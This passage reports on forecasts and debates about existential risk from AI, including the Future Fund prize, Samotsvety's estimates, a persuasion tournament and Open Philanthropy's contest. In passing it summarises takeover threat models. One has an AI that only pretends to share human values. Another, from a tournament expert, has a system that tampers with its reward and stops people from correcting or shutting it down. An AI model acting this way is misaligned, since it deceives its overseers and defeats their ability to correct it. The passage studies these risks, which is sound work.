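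The forecaster Nuño Sempere disliked the thresholds because they gave entrants a reason to leave out opposing evidence, and because two essays that each moved Beckstead halfway might earn nothing. The rules did allow the Fund to split a prize between entries that crossed a threshold together. Sempere preferred to pay for every shift in proportion to its size. Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that small shifts are worth much less than their size suggests. A funder that moves from 50% to 51% redirects about 1% of its money and spends that part about 1% better. A shift ten times as large redirects ten times as much money and improves its use by ten times as much, so it is worth about a hundred times as much. Sempere accepted that large shifts might be more valuable, but still thought it safer to pay people for information than for changing minds. The forecasting team Samotsvety gave its own answers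 to the Fund's questions in 2022.

### The collapse of FTX and the essays that remained

The Fund's staff resigned on 10 November 2022, with six weeks of the contest left. In a letter quoted in Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022), they said that the Fund would probably be unable to honour many grants it had already committed to. FTX filed for bankruptcy, and Beckstead added a note to the announcement saying that the prizes were now very unlikely to be paid, and they never were. Arel (2022), in *Will AI Worldview Prize Funding Be Replaced?*, reported having spent a couple of weeks researching an entry and having planned to spend five more. Eight days after Arel's question, Open Philanthropy announced that it would hold a new contest in 2023, with different judges and less money.

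*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) attacks several premises at once. Grace first published it on 31 August, before the contest opened, and posted it on LessWrong in October, so it may never have been eligible for the prize.

Grace first disputed a claim close to Carlsmith's incentives premise. Companies will want AI systems that pursue goals, but she doubted that they will want the single-minded kind that seizes anything useful to it. She imagined a range of thermostats, from an ordinary one to one that builds a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees. Many useful systems lie in between, bringing about what their users want in familiar situations without searching for strange new ways to do it. If the extreme kind is hard to use safely, buyers have a reason to choose something less extreme, just as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules.

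She disputed the premise that alignment is difficult, arguing that an AI system's values need not match anyone's exactly, since people's values differ too. Image generators that learn from photographs almost never leave the nose off a face, and a system that learns human values from examples might get similarly close. She conceded that this would fail if training produced a system that only pretended to share those values, because its real ones could then be almost anything. Carlsmith worried most about this possibility in his exchange with Garfinkel, so her argument does not settle the main dispute about this premise.

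Grace's case against disempowerment was that humans are powerful mainly because they share and accumulate discoveries, and much less because of individual intelligence. A genius in the Stone Age might spend all day getting a pot of water. The Manhattan Project took 100,000 people several years, even with John von Neumann working on it. An AI system somewhat cleverer than one person should therefore not be able to out-invent a whole society. But Grace guessed that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing existing knowledge and at coordinating, and she thought that enough of them together probably could take over.

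Grace concluded that existential risk from AI was a reasonable concern, but she did not see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely. Her conclusion counts against an estimate above 75% more clearly than it supports one below 7%. She gave no probabilities, although Beckstead had said he most wanted arguments for specific numbers. Lowering the probability of each of the three premises by a little over a fifth would reduce the overall estimate from 15% to 7%. In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) replied that existing work already dealt with her objections, or that a slightly different version of the argument avoided them.

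Trevor Klee disputed the timelines, arguing that a frightening accident like the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, or a military takeover of the technology, would stop AGI from arriving by 2043. He thought Beckstead's 20% estimate for AGI by that date should fall below 2%. A commenter from the FTX Foundation calculated that such an event would have to be about 95% likely and reduce the chance of AGI by about 95%, and Klee agreed. He could have won $500,000 with a much weaker claim, since 71% for each would have halved Beckstead's estimate. Both calculations assume that Beckstead had not already allowed for a backlash, which was a guess on Klee's part because the announcement didn't mention one.

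Klee also objected to putting an exact number on AGI. Beckstead replied that he didn't consider this science, and called it "thoughtfully explaining your bets". He compared it to valuing a fusion company with no revenue, when an investor must decide what price to pay. Klee suggested paying 20 postdoctoral researchers for six months to give the assumptions a solid basis, as climate scientists do. Beckstead did not believe that would be enough, and said the Fund would have organised it if he did.

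In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Alex Bates questioned the use of a single number for each uncertain step. The entry won $25,000 in the successor contest, according to Open Philanthropy.

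## Samotsvety's team forecasts, 2022

Before the Future Fund published its 15% estimate, it asked the forecasting team Samotsvety for estimates. Misha Yagudin, Nuño Sempere and Eli Lifland had started Samotsvety as a team on INFER, a public forecasting platform then called Foretell. They later invited people with very strong forecasting records who left sensible comments, mostly on Good Judgment Open, another public forecasting site. A few of the recruits were superforecasters. Others came through social connections, which Lifland said made the group lean somewhat more towards effective altruism.

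Samotsvety's *Team achievements* reports that the founders' team won Foretell's 2020 and 2021 seasons by wide margins. In 2021 its relative Brier score, where lower is better, was −3.259, against −0.889 for the runner-up and −0.267 for the platform's own "Pro Forecasters". On Good Judgment Open, the twelve members with listed scores had Brier scores 18% to 37% below the median. This is strong evidence of skill at short-term forecasting. But Yagudin, Mann and Sempere (2023) acknowledge in *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines* that most of the questions were about geopolitics and technology and resolved within 12 months, so the record, like the superforecasters', doesn't show how accurate the team is at forecasting for 2070 or 2100.

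### The September 2022 figures

Most members had read Carlsmith's report, though those short of time skimmed it or watched a presentation. The group discussed it section by section over a few weekly meetings. Lifland had expected "tons of skepticism", but almost everyone seemed to put the chance that power-seeking AI would disempower humanity by 2070 at 5% or more, and many at 10% or more. He mentioned this in a book review, and a reader asked for the group's numbers. The FTX Foundation separately asked for answers to three questions, so Lifland surveyed the members and published the results on 9 September 2022.

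| Question | All 11 members | Five members not highly engaged in effective altruism before joining | Lowest and highest answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takeover by 2100 | 25% | 14% | 3% to 91.5% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI, given AGI by 2070 | 38% | 23% | 4% to 98% |
| Transformative AI by 2100 | 81% | 86% | 45% to 99.5% |
| AGI within 20 years | 32% | 26% | 10% to 70% |
| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 77% | 45% to 80% |

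The takeover and transformative AI questions assume that no other catastrophe happens first. The other three questions come from the FTX Foundation and use roughly the Fund's definition of AGI. If Beckstead had adopted the group's 38%, his estimate would have passed the 35% threshold for a $500,000 prize. However, the group's figure covers any existential catastrophe that AI causes, while the Fund's proposition covered only loss of control.

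Comparing the 38% with Carlsmith's estimates requires multiplying it by the chance of AGI by 2070. The group did not publish that chance, but it should lie between their 32% for the next 20 years and their 73% by 2100. The result is between 12% and 28%, well above Carlsmith's original 5% and compatible with his later "more than 10%".

Lifland dropped the lowest and the highest answer, then took the geometric mean of the odds for the rest. For the five invented forecasts used earlier (0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 10% and 50%), this gives 1.7%, compared with 2.2% when all five count. Trimming protects the result against a single careless answer, but it made little difference to Samotsvety's forecasts. The published ranges include the dropped answers, and restoring them raises the 25% to about 27% and the 38% to about 42%.

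The ranges are very wide for people who had studied the same report together. When a commenter asked about this, Lifland replied that large differences on such questions often come from deeply different intuitions, and that a narrow range might have made him worry that members were copying one another. He also said that in a few cases one or two people gave outlying answers at each end and the rest were fairly close together. He did not publish the individual answers, so readers can't tell which questions he meant.

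### Members from outside effective altruism

Lifland calculated the separate figures for five members to reduce concern about in-group bias. Most of the five had little contact with effective altruism before joining, and one shared its outlook but wasn't involved in it.

Their estimates are lower, and the gap between them and their teammates is larger than the table shows, because the figures for all 11 include the five. If trimming changed the five's averages as little as it changed the whole group's, the other six members averaged roughly 40% for takeover and 60% for catastrophe given AGI, compared with 14% and 23% for the five.

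The five gave slightly higher probabilities than the full group to transformative AI and AGI by 2100, though a lower one to AGI within 20 years. So most of the difference in their catastrophe forecasts must come from what they expected to happen once such systems exist, which is covered by the premises after the one on timelines in Carlsmith's chain.

The cause of the difference is harder to identify. Effective altruism may have made the other six more worried, or people who were already worried may have been more likely to join the movement. Five is also a very small sample, and dropping the highest and lowest answers would leave only three. The five were not complete outsiders either, since they had accepted an invitation to a group whose founders cared about AI risk, and several became more involved in effective altruism afterwards.

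Sempere (2023), in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, describes a kind of selection that would not show up in this comparison, because all 11 forecasters drew on the same one-sided set of arguments, whatever their background. A small, intelligent community had spent years producing arguments that AI is dangerous, and no community had put the same effort into arguments against. One of his teammates compared this to Christian apologetics. Someone who thinks the case for AI risk is nonsense will usually work on something else, so the best version of the opposing case may never get written. Even a fair-minded reader would then find that the worried side had better answers.

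### Missing premise values

The group had worked through Carlsmith's report in detail but published no probabilities for his premises. Lifland gave no reasons for the group's figures because the forecasters lacked time to write up their reasoning. To get 38% from Carlsmith's last five premises, a forecaster would have to assign them probabilities with a geometric mean of about 82%, compared with 60% for Carlsmith's 2021 values. The group might have thought alignment was much harder than Carlsmith did, or that recovery from early failures was much less likely. Some members may not have multiplied premises at all.

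Lifland did publish values of his own. His review of Carlsmith's report gave 30% by 2070, and he also went through the premises for the period up to 2100:

0.80 × 0.85 × 0.75 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 35%

He thought alignment would be difficult because controlling an agent much more capable than yourself seems very hard, and he saw little reason for hope in the existing technical work. He gave high-impact failures 90% because, if alignment is so hard that one developer releases a dangerous system, others will probably do the same. He largely accepted Soares's argument that disempowerment would probably follow from the fourth premise, but he left 20% for the possibility that a huge early accident would alert people to the danger, or that killing everyone would turn out to be really hard.

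Lifland said he could imagine ending up anywhere between 10% and 90% after more thought. Less than a week after the group's figures appeared, he put his overall probability of existential catastrophe from AI at about 50% (elifland, 2022, *Forecasting thread*). The 50% figure covers more than misaligned takeover and has no deadline, so it doesn't contradict the 35%.

In his essay, Sempere gave about 40% for the timelines premise and about 10% for "doom". If his 10% refers to the same outcome and period as Lifland's 30%, the timelines premise and everything after it contribute about equally to the threefold gap. Lifland's timelines value is 1.6 times Sempere's, and his probability for everything after that premise is 46% against Sempere's 25%, or about 1.8 times as high. Sempere did not give values for the later premises, so this second difference can't be broken down further.

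He was also uneasy about the social pressure he felt to simply accept Soares's objection to Carlsmith's method. He thought a forecaster should also give some weight to the possibility that catastrophe requires several things to happen, though he distrusted long chains of reasoning built on vague concepts.

Sempere suggested other ways for the group to divide the question. One started with the probability that "we are right about this AGI stuff", followed by whether this made AGI dangerous and whether it would lead to extinction. Another covered whether a model's concepts were robust enough to support a chain of inferences, and how large the risk would be if they weren't. Lifland had said that he or the group might publish forecasts organised around ways of reaching safety, the framing he preferred to Carlsmith's. Neither kind of forecast appears in the list of posts on Samotsvety's site.

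### Whose forecasts to trust

Lifland published a ranking of how much weight he would give to different forecasts of existential risk from AI:

1. Individuals with great judgement who have spent a very long time on the question, such as Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy
2. Samotsvety's combined forecasts
3. A combined forecast from superforecasters
4. AI experts with great judgement who have not spent that long on forecasting the risk

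He was least sure where to rank the AI experts, who he thought might belong as high as second. He gave little weight to almost everything else, including surveys of AI researchers. He thought most researchers had incoherent views because they didn't consider it their job to forecast very powerful AI. In one survey, their answers about when machines would reach human level were wildly different from their answers about when machines would automate all labour. He said he would lower his own probability of AGI by 2100 from 80% to 70% if surveyed researchers gave an average of about 25% and their answers were fairly coherent. If their answers were still very incoherent, the average would have to be about 10%.

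A commenter was puzzled that the group's 25% was about ten times the estimate on Metaculus, a forecasting site open to anyone. Lifland replied that Metaculus rewards people for making shallow forecasts on many questions, and guessed that fewer than 20% of its AI forecasters had done work equivalent to reading Carlsmith's report. This is a reasonable basis for preferring Samotsvety's estimate, but it also means that the group's main advantage was having studied a report in which Carlsmith argues that the risk is real.

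Lifland admitted he was biased, but said he was "pretty confident" from experience that his team was better than superforecasters. When someone asked for evidence, he said the three founders held three of the top four places on INFER, with no superforecaster ahead of them. He also gave two examples of poor forecasts by superforecasters. Shortly before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, they gave an 84% chance of no invasion, while he gave 55%. During the Delta wave of Covid-19, they gave a 14% chance that average daily cases would pass 140,000 and a 2% chance of passing 210,000. Cases peaked at about 150,000. He called this weak evidence, since the 2% event didn't happen, but still thought 2% had been far too low.

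The commenter objected that anyone can find a few occasions when a good group was wrong, and that a fair comparison would use questions chosen in advance. Lifland agreed and said he would be excited to see a tournament between the two. A superforecaster added that superforecasters sometimes don't try as hard as they could, because they have little incentive to research every question deeply. This person thought Samotsvety lacked the larger platforms' diversity and more sophisticated methods of combining forecasts, but that its extra effort mattered more.

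### Later updates

In January 2023, the group made new timeline estimates at the request of the research organisation Epoch, and this time published each person's answers. Eight forecasters gave an average of 31% for AGI by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. The year by which they thought AGI was 50% likely averaged 2041 and ranged from 2034 to 2060. Four months earlier, the group had put the chance of AGI by late 2042 at 32%.

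Yagudin and colleagues attributed the change to having spent more time thinking, gained direct experience with the latest AI systems, and started to imagine progress year by year. But the definition of AGI had also changed. AGI now meant a system that determined questioners could not tell apart from a human who was among the most knowledgeable 5% of people and could consult experts. The organisers told forecasters to follow the spirit of this definition rather than the letter.

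One commenter thought such a system might come long after AI had transformed the economy or become able to take over the world. A catastrophe could then happen without AGI, so he did not want to split the risk into the chance of AGI and the chance of catastrophe given AGI. David Atkinson, who was updating Epoch's review of timelines, fitted a curve to each forecaster's answers before combining them, and got a 28% chance of AGI by 2030, 59% by 2050 and 89% by 2100. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* cites the 28% and warns that the forecasters were more interested in AI than most.

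The January update did not revisit takeover or existential catastrophe, and the group's site lists no later forecast of either. Samotsvety (2024) instead estimated the chances that various catastrophes would directly kill more than a million people in any single year of the following ten. The seven members who took part intended the results partly for Sentinel, which monitors global risks with help from Samotsvety forecasters. The categories overlap, so an AI-invented biological weapon used in a world war would count under AI, biological weapons and war.

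According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland's median year for AGI was 2050 in July 2022, 2031 in April 2025 and 2035 in January 2026. By the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he had moved his forecast for the full automation of coding earlier by about a year and a half.

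## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on subjects such as AI, biological threats, nuclear weapons and climate change. (Some accounts swap the two numbers, which can't be right because 88 superforecasters answered the questions on AI.) The organisers wanted to know how likely each group thought various global disasters were, and whether people who disagreed could change each other's minds. Their report, *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023), is more than 750 pages long.

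The tournament asked participants directly for the probability of each disaster. It also asked dozens of questions about nearer-term events, such as AI test scores and the cost of training a model. Participants did not have to estimate the probability of separate premises, such as alignment being difficult, and multiply the results. Because they spent months arguing about the whole question at once, the tournament is a useful comparison for the exercises based on Carlsmith's premises.

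### Four stages of forecasting and argument

Ezra Karger, an economist and the institute's research director, described the design to Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts. Next, the organisers merged each superforecaster team with an expert team for another round of argument and revision. Finally, every team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise once more. Participants explained their reasoning throughout, and wrote more than five million words.

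All participants had to answer the questions about existential risk, plus a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions. They debated 59 questions. The institute later counted 172, apparently because many of the 59 covered several dates.

The organisers asked participants for at least three hours a week and offered them between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations had helped them most, and the winners received cash prizes. The organisers also set money aside for bonuses in 2024 and 2030, when they could check the shorter-run forecasts.

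### Reciprocal scoring

A bonus for accurate forecasts about 2100 gives forecasters little incentive, since few of them will be alive to collect it. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly. The 2022 tournament instead used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say.

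For each long-run question, participants gave their own probability and predicted both the superforecasters' answer and the experts' answer. The organisers rewarded them for getting the two predictions right, but not for their own probability.

The idea is that if you think a group is careful and well informed, your best guess at its answer is also your best guess at the truth, so you have a reason to research the question properly. Karger stressed that this depends on the group. Someone trying to predict a random New Yorker's answer to a hard question might write 50%, whatever they themselves believed.

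He and his colleagues had tested the method on 1,500 members of the public, using short-run questions whose answers they could check. A third got no reward for accuracy, a third earned money for being close to the truth, and a third earned money for predicting what superforecasters would say. The two paid groups were about equally accurate, and both did better than the unpaid group.

That result may not carry over to AI extinction, because many people think superforecasters are wrong about it. An expert who believes the risk is 10%, but expects superforecasters to say 0.5%, earns the most by predicting 0.5%. Reciprocal scoring then rewards knowledge of other people's opinions rather than knowledge of AI. Partly for this reason, the headline results are the participants' own probabilities, for which they received no reward.

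### Estimates of AI risk

The final medians below come from 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts. Rose Hadshar wrote up these results with the institute's staff.

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe: more than 10% of people die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction: fewer than 5,000 people remain | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
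| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' median forecast was almost six times the superforecasters' for an AI catastrophe by 2100 and eight times theirs for extinction. Dividing each group's extinction forecast by its catastrophe forecast gives a rough estimate of how likely it thought a catastrophe was to lead to extinction, which is 18% for the superforecasters and 25% for the experts. These are ratios of medians, so they may not match any individual's view, but they suggest that the groups disagreed mostly about whether AI would cause a catastrophe, and much less about whether a catastrophe would lead to extinction.

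The gap is much larger for earlier dates. The experts' probability of extinction is 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030 and 37 times for 2050. So some of the disagreement may be about when AI becomes dangerous, although ratios between probabilities as small as one in a million may not mean much.

Neither of the tournament's outcomes matches Carlsmith's. If AI systems took permanent control but left most people alive, he could count it as an existential catastrophe, but it would fit neither of the tournament's outcomes. A commenter on Hadshar's post wondered what the forecasters would have said about a permanent loss of control, since some of their main arguments against extinction were about how hard it is to kill everyone.

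The experts were not more pessimistic about every risk, since both groups put the chance of extinction by 2100 from natural causes such as asteroids at about 0.004%. However, the institute found that people who gave high estimates for AI risk also tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear risks, so a general belief about how fragile the world is may have affected their views on AI.

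When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 extra researchers, among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters put nuclear weapons first only when dividing $50 billion in an imaginary world that spent nothing on preventing catastrophes. The choice of group matters more in other decisions. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), by Matt Clancy, uses the tournament's forecasts of biological catastrophe to estimate whether faster science is worth the danger, and Karger noted that many of its results depend on which group's forecasts it uses.

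People with high reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of risk. Among the top-scoring fifth of AI experts, only five people, the median for extinction by 2100 was 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts. This pattern could also arise without any difference in knowledge of AI, because people often assume that others think as they do. In a tournament where most estimates are low, someone with a low estimate will score well by assuming this. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the participants most worried about AI did overestimate other people's long-range forecasts.

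### Forecasts that assume AGI

The organisers asked about AI extinction conditional on AGI only in a survey after the tournament, which 78 superforecasters and up to 23 AI experts answered. They defined AGI in much the same way as the Future Fund. Their threshold for transformative AI was a year in which the world economy was more than 15% larger than in any earlier year.

| Probability that AI causes human extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts |
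|---|---|---|
| By 2100, with no assumption | 0.225% | 2% |
| By 2100, given AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| By 2200, given AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% |
| By 2100, given transformative AI by 2070 | 1% | 3% |
| By 2200, given transformative AI by 2070 | 3% | 5% |

Assuming AGI by 2070 reduces the gap from a factor of about nine to six, so doubts about whether AGI will arrive in time do not explain most of it. Adding another century reduces it to a little over two. The superforecasters seem to have thought that AGI would take a long time to become deadly, if it ever did.

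Their answers don't fit together well. The chance of extinction by 2100 must be at least the chance of AGI by 2070 times the chance of extinction given AGI. Someone who held both median views, 0.225% for extinction and 1% for extinction given AGI, could give AGI by 2070 a probability of at most 22.5%. But in the tournament, the superforecasters' median date for an advanced AI system was 2060. A 50% chance of AGI by then would make the risk of extinction at least 0.5%, more than twice their median answer. The experts' answers have a similar problem. Their median date was 2046, and half of their 6% risk given AGI is 3%, which is higher than the 2% they gave for extinction by 2100.

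Different definitions might explain this, since the question about advanced AI used a long list of capabilities. The use of medians might too, because the product of two medians need not equal the median of the products. Some participants may also not have thought much about what AGI would mean until they had to assume it for a question. In that case, splitting the question in two would have raised their estimates, whereas Soares and Yudkowsky expected long chains of premises to lower them.

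Even given AGI, the estimates are much lower than the Future Fund's 15% and Samotsvety's 38%. Part of the difference comes from definitions, because those two figures had no deadline for the catastrophe and included futures where humanity survives but loses most of its potential.

### The arguments on each side

Each team wrote a summary of its discussion. Hadshar sorted the arguments by whether advanced AI would arrive in time, have a way and a reason to kill so many people, emerge suddenly, and be misaligned, and whether people would give it power. These topics are close to Carlsmith's premises, so the teams had partly rebuilt his argument on their own. But they gave no probabilities for the steps, and their summaries don't show how much each step contributed to the gap.

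Many of the sceptics doubted that current methods would lead to AGI, and pointed out that enthusiasts had predicted it too early before. They also thought people would notice the danger, regulate AI and keep it away from nuclear weapons. Perhaps their most common argument against extinction was that it would be very hard to leave fewer than 5,000 people alive. One team noted that two million people live in the Sahara and perhaps ten thousand in tribes without outside contact. Another compared such people to raccoons, which humans have never bothered to exterminate because they pose no threat.

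The worried forecasters replied that an AI could kill everyone without meaning to. It might remove oxygen from the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding, or cool the planet to suit its computers. One team's AI expert gave a reason why an AI might harm people deliberately. A system trained to maximise a reward may find it easier to tamper with the reward than to do its job. People who noticed would want to correct it or shut it down, so it would have to stop them to protect its reward. Others expected people to hand over control willingly, because AI would run important systems more efficiently and armies would want faster decisions.

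The argument about remote tribes is a good reason to think extinction is less likely than catastrophe, but it explains little of the disagreement. Both groups thought most AI catastrophes would leave survivors, yet the experts' probability of a catastrophe was almost six times the superforecasters'. The disagreement was more about how soon powerful AI would come, whether it would be misaligned and how competently people would respond.

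### How little the groups moved

In the first stage, before any discussion, the superforecasters' median probability of human extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 0.5%, and the AI experts' was 6%. The final medians were 0.38% and 3%. The gap fell from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, and the experts' median went from twelve times the superforecasters' to about eight times.

Both the superforecasters and the experts lowered their estimates, and the superforecasters ended up further from the experts' original position than they had started. Karger said the change was statistically significant if each forecast counts as independent, which is doubtful for people who had been arguing in teams. He thought news about AI safety might have reassured the experts, and he did not want to put much weight on the result. Overall, the institute concluded in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* that few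 people changed their minds, even among the most active.

According to the blogger Scott Alexander, the institute went back to a few of the forecasters in May 2023, two months after the release of GPT-4, and most of them did not want to revise their answers.

### Explanations for the lack of agreement

Many participants found the tournament exhausting. A commenter on the institute's announcement said that 19% of the superforecasters and 51% of the experts had dropped out. One participant spent about 90 minutes on a single question about pandemics. He often waited more than a week for feedback, and by then he had forgotten his own reasoning. He had about a dozen teammates, most of them using anonymous usernames. Another participant said that only about a third of his group joined the discussion, and that one member believed humanity could not die out unless God decided to end the world.

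Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, thought the persuasion stages were too long, lasting nearly three months when most of the benefit came in the first couple of weeks. The organisers had asked everyone to concentrate on at least 15 questions, but he would have preferred to focus on a few cruxes, such as when unaligned AGI would become dangerous. Karger now agrees there were too many questions. He read many of the discussions as they happened, and said some were excellent while others sounded like two ten-year-olds arguing about something neither understood.

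All this must have made persuasion harder, but tiredness can't be the main reason for the disagreement, because the most active participants hardly changed their views either. In the institute's follow-up, selected opponents spent much longer on AI alone, and their views still did not come much closer together.

A shortage of knowledge about AI is more plausible. Fewer than half of the experts specialised in it, so a mixed team might have had only a few people who could answer technical questions. McCluskey could not get many superforecasters to look closely at recent progress, which they suspected was the same hype that had led to earlier disappointments. His main success was with a man who couldn't see how an AI could ever understand causes. After McCluskey directed him to the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, he began to think the problem might be solvable. But McCluskey doubted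 that the experts knew much more than he did, and suspected that many of the changes of mind were "the blind leading the blind".

People who know more about the arguments for AI risk seem to be more concerned about it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey in which the AI experts who knew least about safety research were the least worried. But someone who finds the danger far-fetched has little reason to read about it, so the survey doesn't show that learning about the arguments makes people worried.

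Ignorance about AI progress also isn't enough to explain the superforecasters' views on risk. They expected AI to have written three *New York Times* bestsellers by 2050, while the experts said 2038. The organisers found few differences between the short-run forecasts of the third of participants most worried about AI and those of the third least worried.

The incentives gave participants little reason to change their minds, since they could win money for being persuasive or for predicting what others would say, but not for improving their own long-run estimates. Karger and colleagues think that as the prospect of an embarrassing mistake became more remote, people looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed. They point out that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. This pattern fits their theory,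 but it also fits a sincere belief that AI will become dangerous only once it is much more capable.

How the organisers recruited experts probably affected the size of the gap. They wrote to laboratories and think tanks, asked professional contacts to pass the invitation on, and chose from about 500 applicants. Of the experts, 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Within Samotsvety, members with fewer links to the movement gave lower estimates of AI risk, so the experts' greater involvement in it may well have raised their median.

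But selection could also have made the gap smaller. Three superforecasters told Karger they would not take part because they didn't believe in the risks, and he thought some of the most worried experts might have been too busy trying to reduce the risks. Selection mainly explains where the two groups started, and would explain why they stayed there only if participants were unusually hard to persuade.

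The background material, which included earlier estimates of AI risk, may also have influenced the forecasts. A commenter counted seven estimates, four of them exactly 5%, and suspected that the experts had stayed close to that number. One participant, who put the risk of AI extinction at 22%, thought others had been reluctant to go above the highest published figures. But the superforecasters received the same material and began at 0.5%, so it can't explain the gap unless experts are much more suggestible than superforecasters.

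The institute found that the public's forecasts of AI extinction depended heavily on how it presented the question. The public's median for extinction by 2100 was 2%, but it fell to 1 in 30 million when the organisers showed people the odds of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked again. In a later version without the rarest examples, some people chose the lowest number on offer. An institute employee expected experts and superforecasters to be less affected, because experts already had opinions and superforecasters are used to probabilities. The institute had not tested this by the time of Karger's interview, so some of the eightfold gap could come from the way people use small numbers.

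Superforecasters seem to have relied on how often similar things had happened before, and experts on theories about how AI might behave. This explanation fits most of the results. The groups agreed about asteroids, which have a long historical record, but disagreed most about AI, without a comparable record to draw on. They also disagreed about whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2100. Growth has never come close to that rate, and the superforecasters gave it a 2% to 3% chance, while the AI experts gave it 25%. If this explanation is right, more facts about AI would not have brought the groups much closer, because they disagreed about whether history was a good guide to something so new.

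### The 2025 accuracy study

By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known, and in September the institute published its analysis of the forecasts. Four of the questions were about how well AI systems would do on particular tests. The table, taken from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
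|---|---|---|
| MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU, an exam across many academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, reached in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did clearly better on all four, though the results surprised them too. Over all 38 questions, however, the best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance.

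The experts may have done well on AI partly because they tend to expect technology to improve quickly, an expectation that made their forecasts about climate technology less accurate. They forecast that machines would be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air per year by 2024. The superforecasters forecast 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts were also further off than the superforecasters on the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity.

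The institute then tested whether forecasters' accuracy was correlated with their views on long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This is a weak test, because the typical participant did no better than two simple formulas, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending current trends. A forecaster may have scored well mainly by predicting that current conditions or trends would continue.

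The table is only weak evidence that the experts are also more likely to be right about catastrophe. Multiplying the ratios between the two groups' probabilities makes the four results about 65 times more probable on the experts' view than on the superforecasters', but this assumes that the results are independent. All four depended on the same general progress in AI, and if they count as roughly one surprise, the factor is closer to three.

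This is evidence about how fast AI is improving, but the two groups' disagreement about risk was mostly about what AGI would do. According to the survey after the tournament, the typical superforecaster's estimate of extinction by 2100 would rise from 0.225% to 1% if they became certain that AGI would arrive by 2070. The experts' figure on the same assumption was 6%. Faster progress than they expected therefore gives superforecasters a reason to raise their estimates, perhaps several times over, but not to adopt the experts' view of what AGI would do.

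More questions come due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The catastrophe forecasts for 2030 will barely help decide who was right. The superforecasters' median implies a 99.99% chance of reaching that year without an AI catastrophe, and the experts' implies 99.65%. If no catastrophe happens, Bayes's rule will shift the odds in the superforecasters' favour by only about a third of one percent.

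## Open Philanthropy's essay contest, 2023

In March 2023 Open Philanthropy opened its replacement for the Future Fund's prize, with almost the same questions. Schukraft and Favaloro (2023), in *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, asked for essays on one of two probabilities:

- that someone develops AGI by 1 January 2043
- that humanity suffers an existential catastrophe because it loses control of an AGI system, given that someone develops AGI by 2070

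Open Philanthropy used "AGI" to mean roughly AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks, at human cost or less. It accepted essays first published as early as September 2022, partly so that people who had started writing for the Future Fund could still enter.

Open Philanthropy offered six prizes totaling $225,000: two of $50,000, two of $37,500 and two of $25,000. The Future Fund had offered its largest prizes only to entrants who moved a probability past a threshold, but Open Philanthropy would pay the six best entrants whether or not anyone's estimate changed. Under Open Philanthropy's *AI Worldviews Contest Official Rules* (2023), judges scored finalists from 0 to 10 on two criteria. Considerations that changed a judge's beliefs carried two-thirds of the weight, and clarifying the concepts behind those beliefs carried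 one-third. An essay could therefore do well by showing the judges what to research next. This addressed several complaints about the earlier prize, but it also meant that a win didn't show that an essay had changed anyone's mind.

The judges were Open Philanthropy employees, and the organisers kept their names secret so that entrants would not tailor essays to one person's beliefs. The organisers published the range of the judges' starting probabilities, which was about 10% to 45% for AGI by 2043 and about 5% to 50% for catastrophe given AGI by 2070. The Future Fund's estimates of 20% and 15% fall inside these ranges. A fully convincing argument that the risk of catastrophe was 15% should therefore have raised the lowest judge's estimate from about 5% and lowered the highest judge's from about 50%.

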